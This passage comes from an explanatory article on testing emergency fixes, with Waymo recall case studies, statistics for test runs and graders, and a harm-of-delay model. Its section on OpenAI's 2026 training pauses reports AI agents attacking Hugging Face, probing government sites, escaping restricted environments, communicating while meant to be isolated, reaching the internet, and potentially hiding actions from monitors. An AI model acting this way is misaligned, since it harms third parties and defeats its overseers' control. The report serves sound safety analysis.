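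The word "majority" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents or the distance driven. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year then passed before the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, even a fix that cut the rate of incidents by 80 per cent would leave slightly more incidents after the fix than before it. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to report the car and an officer to act on the report.

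Some of the later incidents may also have other causes. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a weak source that rewrites other outlets' reporting, describes a robotaxi that stopped behind a bus in January 2026, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. To catch this kind of error, a simulator has to include the remote worker, who has an incomplete view and can be wrong, as well as the driving software.

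### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Because the car had detected the water, the fix had to change how it responded. Log replay could show whether a candidate fix would make the car decide to stop at that point, but not whether the car would stop safely on a fast, wet road with traffic behind it.

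The same day, Waymo changed its weather controls and the cars' maps as a temporary measure to keep the cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall report on 6 May. NHTSA replied that the report lacked the required description of a remedy and asked for an amended report.

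The April restrictions did not keep every car out of floodwater. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Those streets may have been slower roads that the restrictions did not cover, in which case the restrictions worked as designed but were too narrow.

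A temporary measure can have faults of its own, though operators tend to think of it as the safe option while they test the real fix. Waymo's measure depended on knowing which roads would flood and when. The company could have tested it in an afternoon, without a driving simulator, by applying the new rules to weather records from past storms and checking whether the rules would have closed the roads that flooded. It is unclear from Waymo's recall report whether anyone did this.

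### Freeway roadworks

The freeway fault has the longest history of the three. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, lists 13 incidents and mentions others. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures.

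On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. A passenger in a May incident told CBS News that his car sped up amid construction signs and flashing lights. Waymo said that in the seven cases the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, or may have given more weight to avoiding some other hazard. A better list of planned closures may have been enough for the Phoenix ramps, but it would not have corrected the second problem.

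Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing a remedy on 16 June, but the report it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, for a recall of 3,871 cars, described that remedy only in general terms. The July amendment is more specific. The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car down when it might be inside them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closed area. The last cars received the update on 29 June.

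Freeway driving "began to resume" on 25 June, according to the amended report, but passengers had to wait until 30 July. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reports that the service returned first in Phoenix, with other cities to follow. Waymo may have spent those five weeks running cars on freeways without public passengers, which would have been a valuable check, but neither account mentions it. The company credited software updates, including "advanced scene recognition", and published no test results.

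### Did the fix fail?

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the new recall documents, which list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. All eleven happened at least three months after the last car received the June software and at least two months after passengers returned to the freeways.

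The holding measure also came more slowly than in May. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), three Waymo cars entered roadworks on Route 101, near Burlingame, on 5 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 6 November another Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets. If Waymo had stopped freeway service on 7 November, the three incidents of 9 November would not have happened.

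The June checks either let through software that could still drive into a closed lane or failed to protect against a later change that made it do so again. That is a serious criticism of the checks as a whole, but it isn't evidence against simulation in particular, because Waymo may have missed the problem in a simulator, seen it and judged it rare enough to accept, or relied mostly on road tests.

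Waymo could argue that the autumn fault was different. The June recall concerns roadworks, while the company attributes the November recall, which covers 4,488 cars, to "unusual circumstances" in which a car enters a closed lane and keeps driving. This argument is somewhat convincing for the police incident, because the June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in roadworks, and nothing in the accounts of 6 November suggests that there were any. It is much weaker for Burlingame, where the cars entered an active construction closure, as seven others had in the same region in May. The DMV treats the incidents as recurrences and told CBS News that they came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

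New locations do not explain the Burlingame incident either. Some of the other autumn incidents might have happened on roads that were new to the fleet, but the press accounts do not give all the locations. Waymo had no freeway service in Texas in June, and by November *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) listed Austin among five areas with freeway driving.

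Greater mileage could explain more of it. Waymo listed 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. If its cars covered the same freeway distance each day in both periods, the rate per mile fell by only about 20 per cent. If they covered three times as much each day in the autumn, it fell by about 73 per cent. Waymo's reports do not give freeway mileage or the number of closures its cars handled correctly, which would be more useful. The restrictions in April and May also make the spring total hard to compare with other periods.

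Another possibility is that the June fix worked until an ordinary release undid part of it. The school-bus fault makes this plausible, and nobody has reported a closed-lane incident between 30 July and the end of September. Rerunning the 13 spring incidents, and variants of them, before every later release would protect against this with little effort. The public accounts do not identify the software versions involved in the autumn, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix stopped working or never fully worked.

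A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, called the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology. The company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

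A driving system can perform well on average over millions of miles of ordinary driving and still have a serious weakness at roadworks, where people may be standing in the lane. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because of the danger to roadworkers, and it will lift the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. After two corrective efforts in one year, the DMV has good reason to ask how many closures the next candidate software has met, how many of those were real rather than simulated, and how many it drove into.

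## How many test runs the available time allows

If a robotaxi drives through 180 simulated lane closures without entering a closed lane, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.7 per cent. The engineer can use the same arithmetic for a refund agent, to work out how much she can learn from an hour of testing.

### When nothing fails

Let p be the share of conversations that the candidate would get wrong if the test went on for ever. It passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the engineer rules out any p that would produce such a clean series less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

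p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Alcobaça and colleagues generated 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, so the shop can reasonably assume 600 an hour. An hour of runs without a failure would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.5 per cent, and a day without one (14,400 runs) would put it at about 0.02 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without a failure, or about 21 days. With ten times the computing capacity it would take about two days, provided the model's supplier allows that much traffic.

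The 0.5 per cent limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero. But a candidate that pays a wrong refund in one conversation out of 200 would still get through 600 runs without a mistake about one time in 20. One failure in the test raises the limit to 0.8 per cent, and two raise it to about 1 per cent. If the engineer then rewrites the prompt line, she has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

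The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If she runs 30 conversations 20 times each, she has 600 runs. But if the customer's wording largely determines whether the agent fails, she has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the limit is about 10 per cent. Wording can matter a great deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. Phi-4, a small open model, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. Six hundred different conversations are therefore usually better than 30 repeated ones, except when the engineer wants to know how often one particular conversation fails.

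Finding an unknown fault takes more data than ruling out a known one, because an audit may need about ten examples to detect the unknown fault. Assuming it needs ten, and allowing for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues calculated that a search of about 700,000 live ChatGPT replies could rule out only those that occur in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, so fewer than ten appearances would be very unlikely. For a known fault, if a reliable grader found no failures, the same number of replies would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000. The shop would need seven weeks to run 700,000 conversations.

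### Comparing two failure rates

Often the engineer wants to know whether the candidate is better or worse than the old version. If the two versions have true failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs she needs for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the size she specified.

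Suppose the old agent fails 2 per cent of the time and she hopes the candidate fails 1 per cent of the time. The square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. She would therefore need about 2,300 runs of each version, which would take nearly eight hours in all. Detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent would need only about 200 runs of each, or 40 minutes in all. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent would need about 10,800 of each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

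The same numbers apply to a regression. Suppose the new refund line raises the rate of wrongly refused claims from 1 to 2 per cent, and the engineer has an hour, enough to run 300 conversations with each version. She has only about a one in six chance of detecting the increase, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the fix has done no harm.

She can often do better by running both versions on the same inputs. Some conversations are harder than others, and if each version gets a different set, one may do worse through bad luck. With a shared set, the cases that both versions pass or both fail cancel out. Let b be the share of inputs on which only the old version fails, and c the share on which only the candidate fails. The bracket in the formula becomes

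b + c − (b − c)²

and n is now the number of shared inputs. In the best case, the candidate fixes half of the old failures and adds none, so b is 1 per cent and c is zero. The engineer then needs about 780 inputs, or 1,560 runs, instead of 4,600. If the failures are purely random, so that the same conversation fails on one run and passes on the next, the two versions will rarely fail together and she saves nothing.

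### Stopping early

If an engineer in a hurry checks the results as they come in and stops once they look convincing, an ordinary significance test will produce more false alarms. Early results vary widely, and each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. If she checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of finding a difference between two equally good versions rises from 5 to about 19 per cent, so she might release a useless fix. Huawei's replay system avoids this by allowing early rejection but never early acceptance.

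A sequential probability ratio test allows both. The engineer first chooses a failure rate she would accept, p₀, and a higher one she would not, p₁. She also chooses α, the chance of rejecting a candidate whose rate is p₀, and β, the chance of accepting one whose rate is p₁. The test keeps a running score, L, which measures how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

- L starts at 1.
- After a failure, she multiplies L by p₁/p₀.
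- After a pass, she multiplies L by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).
- She rejects the candidate if L reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts it if L falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues.

Suppose the shop would accept wrong refunds in 0.5 per cent of conversations but not in 2 per cent, and sets both error chances at 5 per cent. The candidate is rejected if L reaches 19 and passes if L falls to 1/19. Each failure multiplies L by 4, and each successful run multiplies it by about 0.985. With no failures, the candidate passes after 194 runs, or about 20 minutes. Each failure means roughly 91 more successful runs are needed to pass, and the candidate is rejected if three of the first 82 runs fail.

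A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 525 runs. The sequential test takes roughly 340 on average if the true rate is 0.5 per cent and 250 if it is 2 per cent. It can take much longer if the true rate is between the two, so the engineer should decide beforehand on a maximum number of runs and what to do if she reaches it.

She should also count results in the order the conversations started. When many run at once, the short ones finish first, but a wrong refund may come in a long one, where the customer argues for ten messages. If she counts results as they arrive, she could accept the candidate before any difficult conversation has finished.

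### Concentrating on risky cases

As in a traffic replay, the engineer can add extra risky cases to a random sample. To estimate the overall failure rate, she then has to give each group its proper weight:

overall failure rate = sum of (group's share of real traffic × failure rate in that group)

Suppose late claims for faulty goods, like the one for the kettle, make up 0.1 per cent of all messages. The engineer uses her 600 runs on 300 of these claims and 300 other messages. The candidate wrongly refuses 60 of the late claims, or 20 per cent, and makes no other mistakes. This adds 0.1% × 20% = 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A random sample of 600 messages would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of including any of these failures.

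An engineer can infer little from that estimate about the other 99.9 per cent of traffic. With no failures in 300 ordinary messages, the upper limit on the failure rate for that traffic is 1 per cent, 50 times the contribution from the kettle claims. A single failure among those 300 would have added 0.33 percentage points to the estimate. Targeted sampling is very efficient when the engineer knows where the fault is, but each run she uses there leaves one fewer for finding faults elsewhere.

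Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate how many of the posts its users view break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how existing safety models give each post a risk score. Posts with high scores and many views are more likely to enter the sample, and the estimate then corrects for this. Every post has some chance of selection, however harmless it looks. Less accurate risk scores mainly widen the margin of error rather than bias the estimate. The shop could use a simple score, such as one point each for a refund request, an old order and a fault report, as long as some runs still go to messages that score zero.

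Engineers with access to a model's weights can target its outputs as well as its inputs. Angell and colleagues altered the internal activations of small open models to make harmful answers more likely. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. A harmful answer that the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to give counted as one thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates, and could estimate failure rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The estimate would also be poor if the altered model rarely failed in the same way as the original.

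A shop that rents its model cannot alter it like this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It generates prompts from a fixed random distribution, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, varies them and repeats. If a tenth are kept in each of three rounds, about 1 in 1,000 prompts from the original distribution would produce behaviour as extreme as the final group's. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method could estimate the chance of an extremely long answer, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

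However, the method needs a fault that varies by degree, as answer length does. The shop's agent either pays a wrong refund or doesn't, so there is no obvious way to tell which correct refusals came closest to failing. The prompts are also artificial token sequences that customers wouldn't write, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in live use.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

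So far, these calculations have assumed that the engineer knows which runs failed. In practice, a grader labels them and makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. The observed rate combines correct flags and false ones:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

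Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the grader flags 1.0 per cent of replies, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. The true failure rate is 0.005/0.895, or about 0.56 per cent. A sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 56 real failures. The grader would catch about 50 of them and also flag about 50 good replies, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

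*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction works only if the grader flags a higher share of failures than of good replies. If the two rates are close, the correction divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in either rate changes the answer greatly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability.

The engineer also has to measure the two rates on replies that people have already labelled, and extra test runs will not make up for too few labelled replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader that accepts 30 per cent of bad replies and rejects 10 per cent of good ones. For that grader, narrowing the 95 per cent confidence interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled replies, even with unlimited test runs.

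For rare faults, the false-positive rate matters most. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its flags are false. They apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the observed rate. In the shop's example, the false-positive rate is half the observed rate. It would be hard to measure precisely, because one false flag among 200 good replies is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per cent. Estimating a rate of 0.5 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points would mean labelling about 19,000 good replies.

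Reading the flagged replies is much quicker. If two people check the 100 flags and confirm 50, they have removed the false positives, and the engineer can estimate the failure rate by dividing the confirmed rate by the sensitivity, which gives 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 per cent. She also needs the flags checked in a zero-failure test, because with a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, even a perfect candidate would get through 600 runs without a flag only about 5 per cent of the time.

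People who review only the conversations a grader flags will not find the failures it missed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, mostly for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as mishandled order confirmations. If a check never flags a real failure, its sensitivity is zero and no correction can recover the true failure rate.

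The main problem was the pass/fail check, not the language model grading these conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the check failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a breach of a few fixed rules, so none of the notes counted as failures. This is one company's system, but an engineer who connects a grader to a simulator on a Saturday afternoon could easily make the same mistake. She can test for it in minutes by running Saturday's wrong refunds through both the grader and the pass/fail check to see whether they fail.

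*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, makes the same point about drug trials. It gives the 3/n rule for trials in which no harm appeared, but first discusses how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the shop's grader catches a share s of failures and flags nothing in n runs, the limit becomes about 3/(n × s). For 600 runs, that is 0.56 per cent if the grader catches 90 per cent of failures and 1.5 per cent if it catches one third.

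### From ten minutes to a week

This table assumes 600 independent runs an hour and a grader that makes no mistakes. The third column applies if the engineer uses every run on the candidate. The fourth applies if she splits the runs equally between the two versions, gives them different inputs, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a regression.

| Time | Runs | Upper limit if nothing fails | Smallest detectable rise from a 1% failure rate | Reasonable use in the refund case |
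|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 100 | 3% | To about 16% | Reject a line that plainly does not work |
| One hour | 600 | 0.5% | To about 5% | Test new variants and late claims for faulty goods |
| One day | 14,400 | 0.02% | To about 1.5% | Look for moderate side effects in ordinary traffic |
| One week | 100,800 | 0.003% | To about 1.2% | Measure small changes in common behaviour |

The engineer can usually find out within the first hour whether the fix works on the kind of failure that prompted it. Ruling out a modest rise in some other kind of mistake takes most of a day or longer, unless running the old and fixed versions on the same inputs saves a lot of time. Even a week of testing without failures would not rule out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

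All of these limits describe the candidate's behaviour in the simulator. More runs reduce random error but not the simulator's bias. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, mainly because of poor fidelity, and a larger sample would not have corrected that. If the shop's simulator understated wrong refunds by the same factor, a day of runs with no wrong refunds would imply a live limit of about 0.4 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent, little better than the limit from an hour of such runs in an accurate simulator.

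## Weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of a bad fix

A day of testing rules out more problems with a fix than an hour does, but a fault that is still live keeps doing harm all day. The engineer can compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a bad fix using a short calculation. The model below and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### How long to test

Let h be the harm the fault does in each hour before the fix goes live. Let p(t) be the chance that the candidate is bad and that t hours of testing have not revealed it. Let D be the harm a bad fix would do before the operator reversed it. The engineer wants the testing time that minimises the expected total:

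h·t + p(t)·D

Suppose one unit of harm is £10. The agent's wrong refunds cost the shop £100 an hour, so h is 10. A bad fix might turn away hundreds of customers with valid claims before anyone noticed, and the shop puts that harm at £10,000, so D is 1,000. The engineer thinks there is a one in five chance that her new prompt line is bad. She also thinks that every four hours of testing would cut the remaining chance by about 63 per cent:

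p(t) = 0.2·e^(−t/4)

Testing then reduces the expected harm of a bad fix at a rate of p(t)·D/4 units an hour. She should stop when that rate has fallen to h, because from then on each hour costs more than it saves. Solving for t gives

t = 4 × ln(50/h)

With h at 10, the answer is about 6.4 hours. If the fault did 50 units of harm an hour or more, she should release the fix at once.

A holding measure can allow more time for testing. Suppose the shop withdraws the refund tool and has staff pay refunds by hand, which costs only £10 an hour in overtime and delays to customers. This reduces h to 1 and makes the best testing time about 15.6 hours. If she starts at four on Saturday afternoon, she can test until about half past seven on Sunday morning.

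| Choice | Harm per hour of waiting | Chance of an undetected bad fix | Harm from waiting | Expected harm from a bad fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 10 | 20% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Test for 6.4 hours, no holding measure | 10 | 4% | 64 | 40 | 104 |
| Test for 6.4 hours with the tool withdrawn | 1 | 4% | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Test for 15.6 hours with the tool withdrawn | 1 | 0.4% | 16 | 4 | 20 |

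The holding measure cuts the expected harm by more than half even if the engineer tests no longer than before, and the extra testing it allows halves the remaining harm. Waymo gained time in the same way in May 2026, when it restricted freeway driving four weeks before the first cars received new software.

This only works while h stays low. Refund requests pile up, and the staff who volunteered for Saturday evening may not want to work on Monday too. If h rises from 1 to 5 units an hour, the engineer should use the higher figure from then on, which may mean stopping sooner.

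### Faults the tests cannot find

The formula for p(t) is too kind to the simulator, because it lets the chance of an undetected fault fall towards zero. Suppose instead that a quarter of the original risk comes from conditions that the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as a payment service that loses confirmations. Then

p(t) = 0.05 + 0.15·e^(−t/4)

With the refund tool withdrawn, the best testing time barely changes, at 14.5 hours. But the expected total harm rises from 20 units to about 68, and 50 of those come from faults that no amount of simulated testing would find.

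The engineer can reduce those 50 units only by lowering D, for example by limiting who gets the fix at first. Suppose the repaired agent handles one refund request in ten for a day while staff handle the rest, and the shop would notice a bad fix by the end of that day. If it would have taken just as long to notice after a full release, D falls from 1,000 to 100, and the best testing time before release drops to about 5.3 hours.

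The other 90% of customers still bear the original harm, or what remains of it under the holding measure, which adds 0.9 units an hour, or about 22 for the day. Including this harm, the expected total is about 36 units with the limited release, compared with 68 for releasing to everyone after 14.5 hours. If the simulator could find every fault given enough time, the same limited release would raise the total from 20 units to 32. The day of limited release reduces the expected harm here only because the simulator misses some faults, as real simulators do.

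D may also fall by less than the reduction in users suggests. If the shop checks its refusals every evening, a bad fix that reaches a tenth of customers does about a tenth of the harm before the check. But if the shop notices the problem only after the twentieth complaint, roughly as many customers are harmed as in a full release, and it takes ten times as long to reach that number.

### What the operator rarely knows

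A real operator has to guess most of these numbers. The shop can at least count wrong refunds in its payment records, but in many incidents h is unclear even to people with much better information. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing OpenAI used just to investigate one incident. The total cost is unknown.

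The starting risk of a bad fix is even harder to estimate. An operator with a record of past fixes can use the share that failed, though emergency fixes probably fail more often than routine ones. Huawei's replay system rejected 38 of 83 routine patches, so a starting risk of one in five is not obviously pessimistic, although some of those patches may have been useless rather than harmful. D depends mostly on how soon somebody would notice the problem. Anthropic took four days to withdraw a single harmful line from Claude Code's prompt, even with good engineers and many users.

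Even rough guesses are useful, because the best testing time doesn't depend heavily on them. Doubling D adds only 2.8 hours. If the engineer has no holding measure and assumes D is 1,000 when it is really 500 or 2,000, she will test for 6.4 hours, and the expected harm will be about a tenth higher than with the best testing time.

The quality of the tests makes a bigger difference. If they found faults five times more slowly, the best testing time without a holding measure would be zero, because waiting would do more harm than the tests could prevent. An operator with weak tests should therefore work on a holding measure and a limited release rather than simply test for longer.

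Adding the two harms together also hides a judgement about whose harm counts. The shop loses money when a refund is wrongly granted and the customer does when one is wrongly refused, but the shop puts a number on both losses and will be tempted to value its own more carefully. When the possible harms include injuries as well as money, no formula can determine how to weigh one against the other, but whoever does the weighing should record the values they used.

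### Preparing restrictions in advance

The shop could withdraw its refund tool within minutes because someone had built the agent with a way to switch off a single tool. paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, a personal blog post about software releases, points out that adding such a switch during an outage requires the kind of release the team is trying to avoid.

O'Brien and colleagues argued early on that developers should build these controls before an AI system needs them. The restrictions in their 2023 framework range from limits on users, requests and features to bans on high-stakes uses and shutdown. The framework divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides what would trigger each restriction and who has the authority to impose it, and arranges a fallback for customers. The developer also writes the restrictions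 into its contracts, so that customers know they may lose access at short notice.

The fallbacks determine how much harm the holding measure itself does, but exempting some customers can also let the original harm continue. In one of the framework's invented cases, criminals and political operatives misuse a model after its developer raises customers' hourly request limit. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services, and keeps it in place for several months while it identifies the people responsible. In a second case, the developer considers keeping access for approved customers but shuts the model down completely because attackers might break into their accounts.

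O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to be reluctant to use these measures. Restrictions lose money and damage a company's reputation, and customers may move to a competitor that keeps its model running. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had come to depend on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks have built into their systems would be much harder, so these easy early cases may be a poor guide to what companies will do later.

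The framework prompted some further writing, but there is little direct evidence that developers adopted it. In a January 2024 summary, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that it was no "silver bullet" and that the industry still needed a standard procedure for incidents and secure ways to report them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) then treated the restrictions as one part of a wider set of overlapping defences, and added that they depend on continuous logging and on thresholds for action.

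By August 2026, OpenAI had a rule of this kind for its own training and internal testing. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The company does not mention the 2023 framework, so it may have developed the rule independently. Because the rule establishes beforehand that doubt is a reason to pause, engineers do not have to argue for a pause during an incident, when they may be tired.

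### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Even a well-rehearsed off switch can cause an incident, as this example from non-AI software shows. Cloudflare runs a network that carries and filters traffic for many websites. In early December 2025, it was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed critical flaw in React Server Components, a common tool for building websites.

To catch attacks, Cloudflare's filter had to examine more of each incoming request. According to Cloudflare's own report (2025), engineers began raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte through a system that applies changes gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customer traffic did not depend on the tool, so they turned it off. They made this second change through a different system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds.

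On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, turning off the tool triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that used those servers together with Cloudflare's standard filtering rules began returning errors for nearly every request. The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes, but restoring service took 25 minutes from the start of the outage.

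The urgent protection was being released gradually, and a small supporting change caused the damage. In the delay model, that second change had a very large D and almost no h of its own, because leaving the testing tool on would not have directly harmed any customer. It may have felt urgent because it was part of urgent work. A trial on one server with the older software and the standard rules would almost certainly have exposed the error within minutes, since nearly every request failed.

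The engineers followed the written procedure and turned off the tool with a killswitch, which Cloudflare had used successfully in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on this type of rule. The shop could make the same mistake with its refund tool. If the agent has never run without the tool, it might tell customers that their refund is on its way and pass nothing to the staff. An operator can test a holding measure on a quiet day, when h is zero.

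Cloudflare already knew about the danger because a different change had spread across its whole network at once on 18 November and caused a longer outage. The company believed that the safeguards it planned after that outage would have limited the second one, but it had not finished installing them. After the second outage, it froze changes to its network. On 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all its other work. It later built a tool that gives configuration changes the same gradual release, health monitoring and automatic rollback that its ordinary software changes already had.

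### OpenAI's training pauses

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and used the time to repair and test the systems that contain them. These pauses mainly affected models in training and internal use, so no customers were waiting for a fix to a live product. Otherwise, choosing between restarting and testing for longer was much like deciding when to release an emergency fix to a live system.

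The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters that let its frontier models run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before resuming it. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Smaller runs are a way to lower D, because a model that misbehaves in one is less capable and has fewer machines to use.

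The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. News reports differ on the date. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) follows OpenAI's own report and dates the incident to 20 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, probably a typo for 20. The news agency ANI quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also puts the start at 20 September.

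Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed a separate set of incidents from the summer. OpenAI seems to have made the pause public that day. If some training stopped only then, that part of the pause lasted six days.

During the pause, OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments in which its models train. According to ANI, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI had set up some of its services. These weaknesses let agents escape their environments, move between systems, communicate when they should have been isolated, and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and told the suppliers concerned. It also barred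 internet access when it resumed training.

The extra testing was clearly useful in this case, because the other weaknesses would have remained if OpenAI had corrected only the one configuration error and restarted on 21 September. But the company said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be routes that are harder to exploit, or that the monitors would detect only after an agent had used them.

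Outsiders have not confirmed the repairs either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said on 22 October that they had not verified the fixes.

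Waiting harms OpenAI, which says the delay greatly hurt its research, but if a bad repair lets an agent escape, much of the damage falls on others. By October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer that considers only the harm to itself will therefore tend to restart training too early, which is a reason to have someone outside the company check the repairs first.

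### Releasing at once, or always checking something

The case for releasing an untested emergency fix is strong only when the operator has no holding measure, or when the available one would itself do serious harm, such as cutting off a system that emergency services rely on. Some engineers would release the fix immediately, and their best argument is that waiting is already causing harm, while a bad fix only might. In the model, immediate release is right whenever h is high enough. But the same argument usually better supports an immediate holding measure, which doesn't require anyone to have understood the fault.

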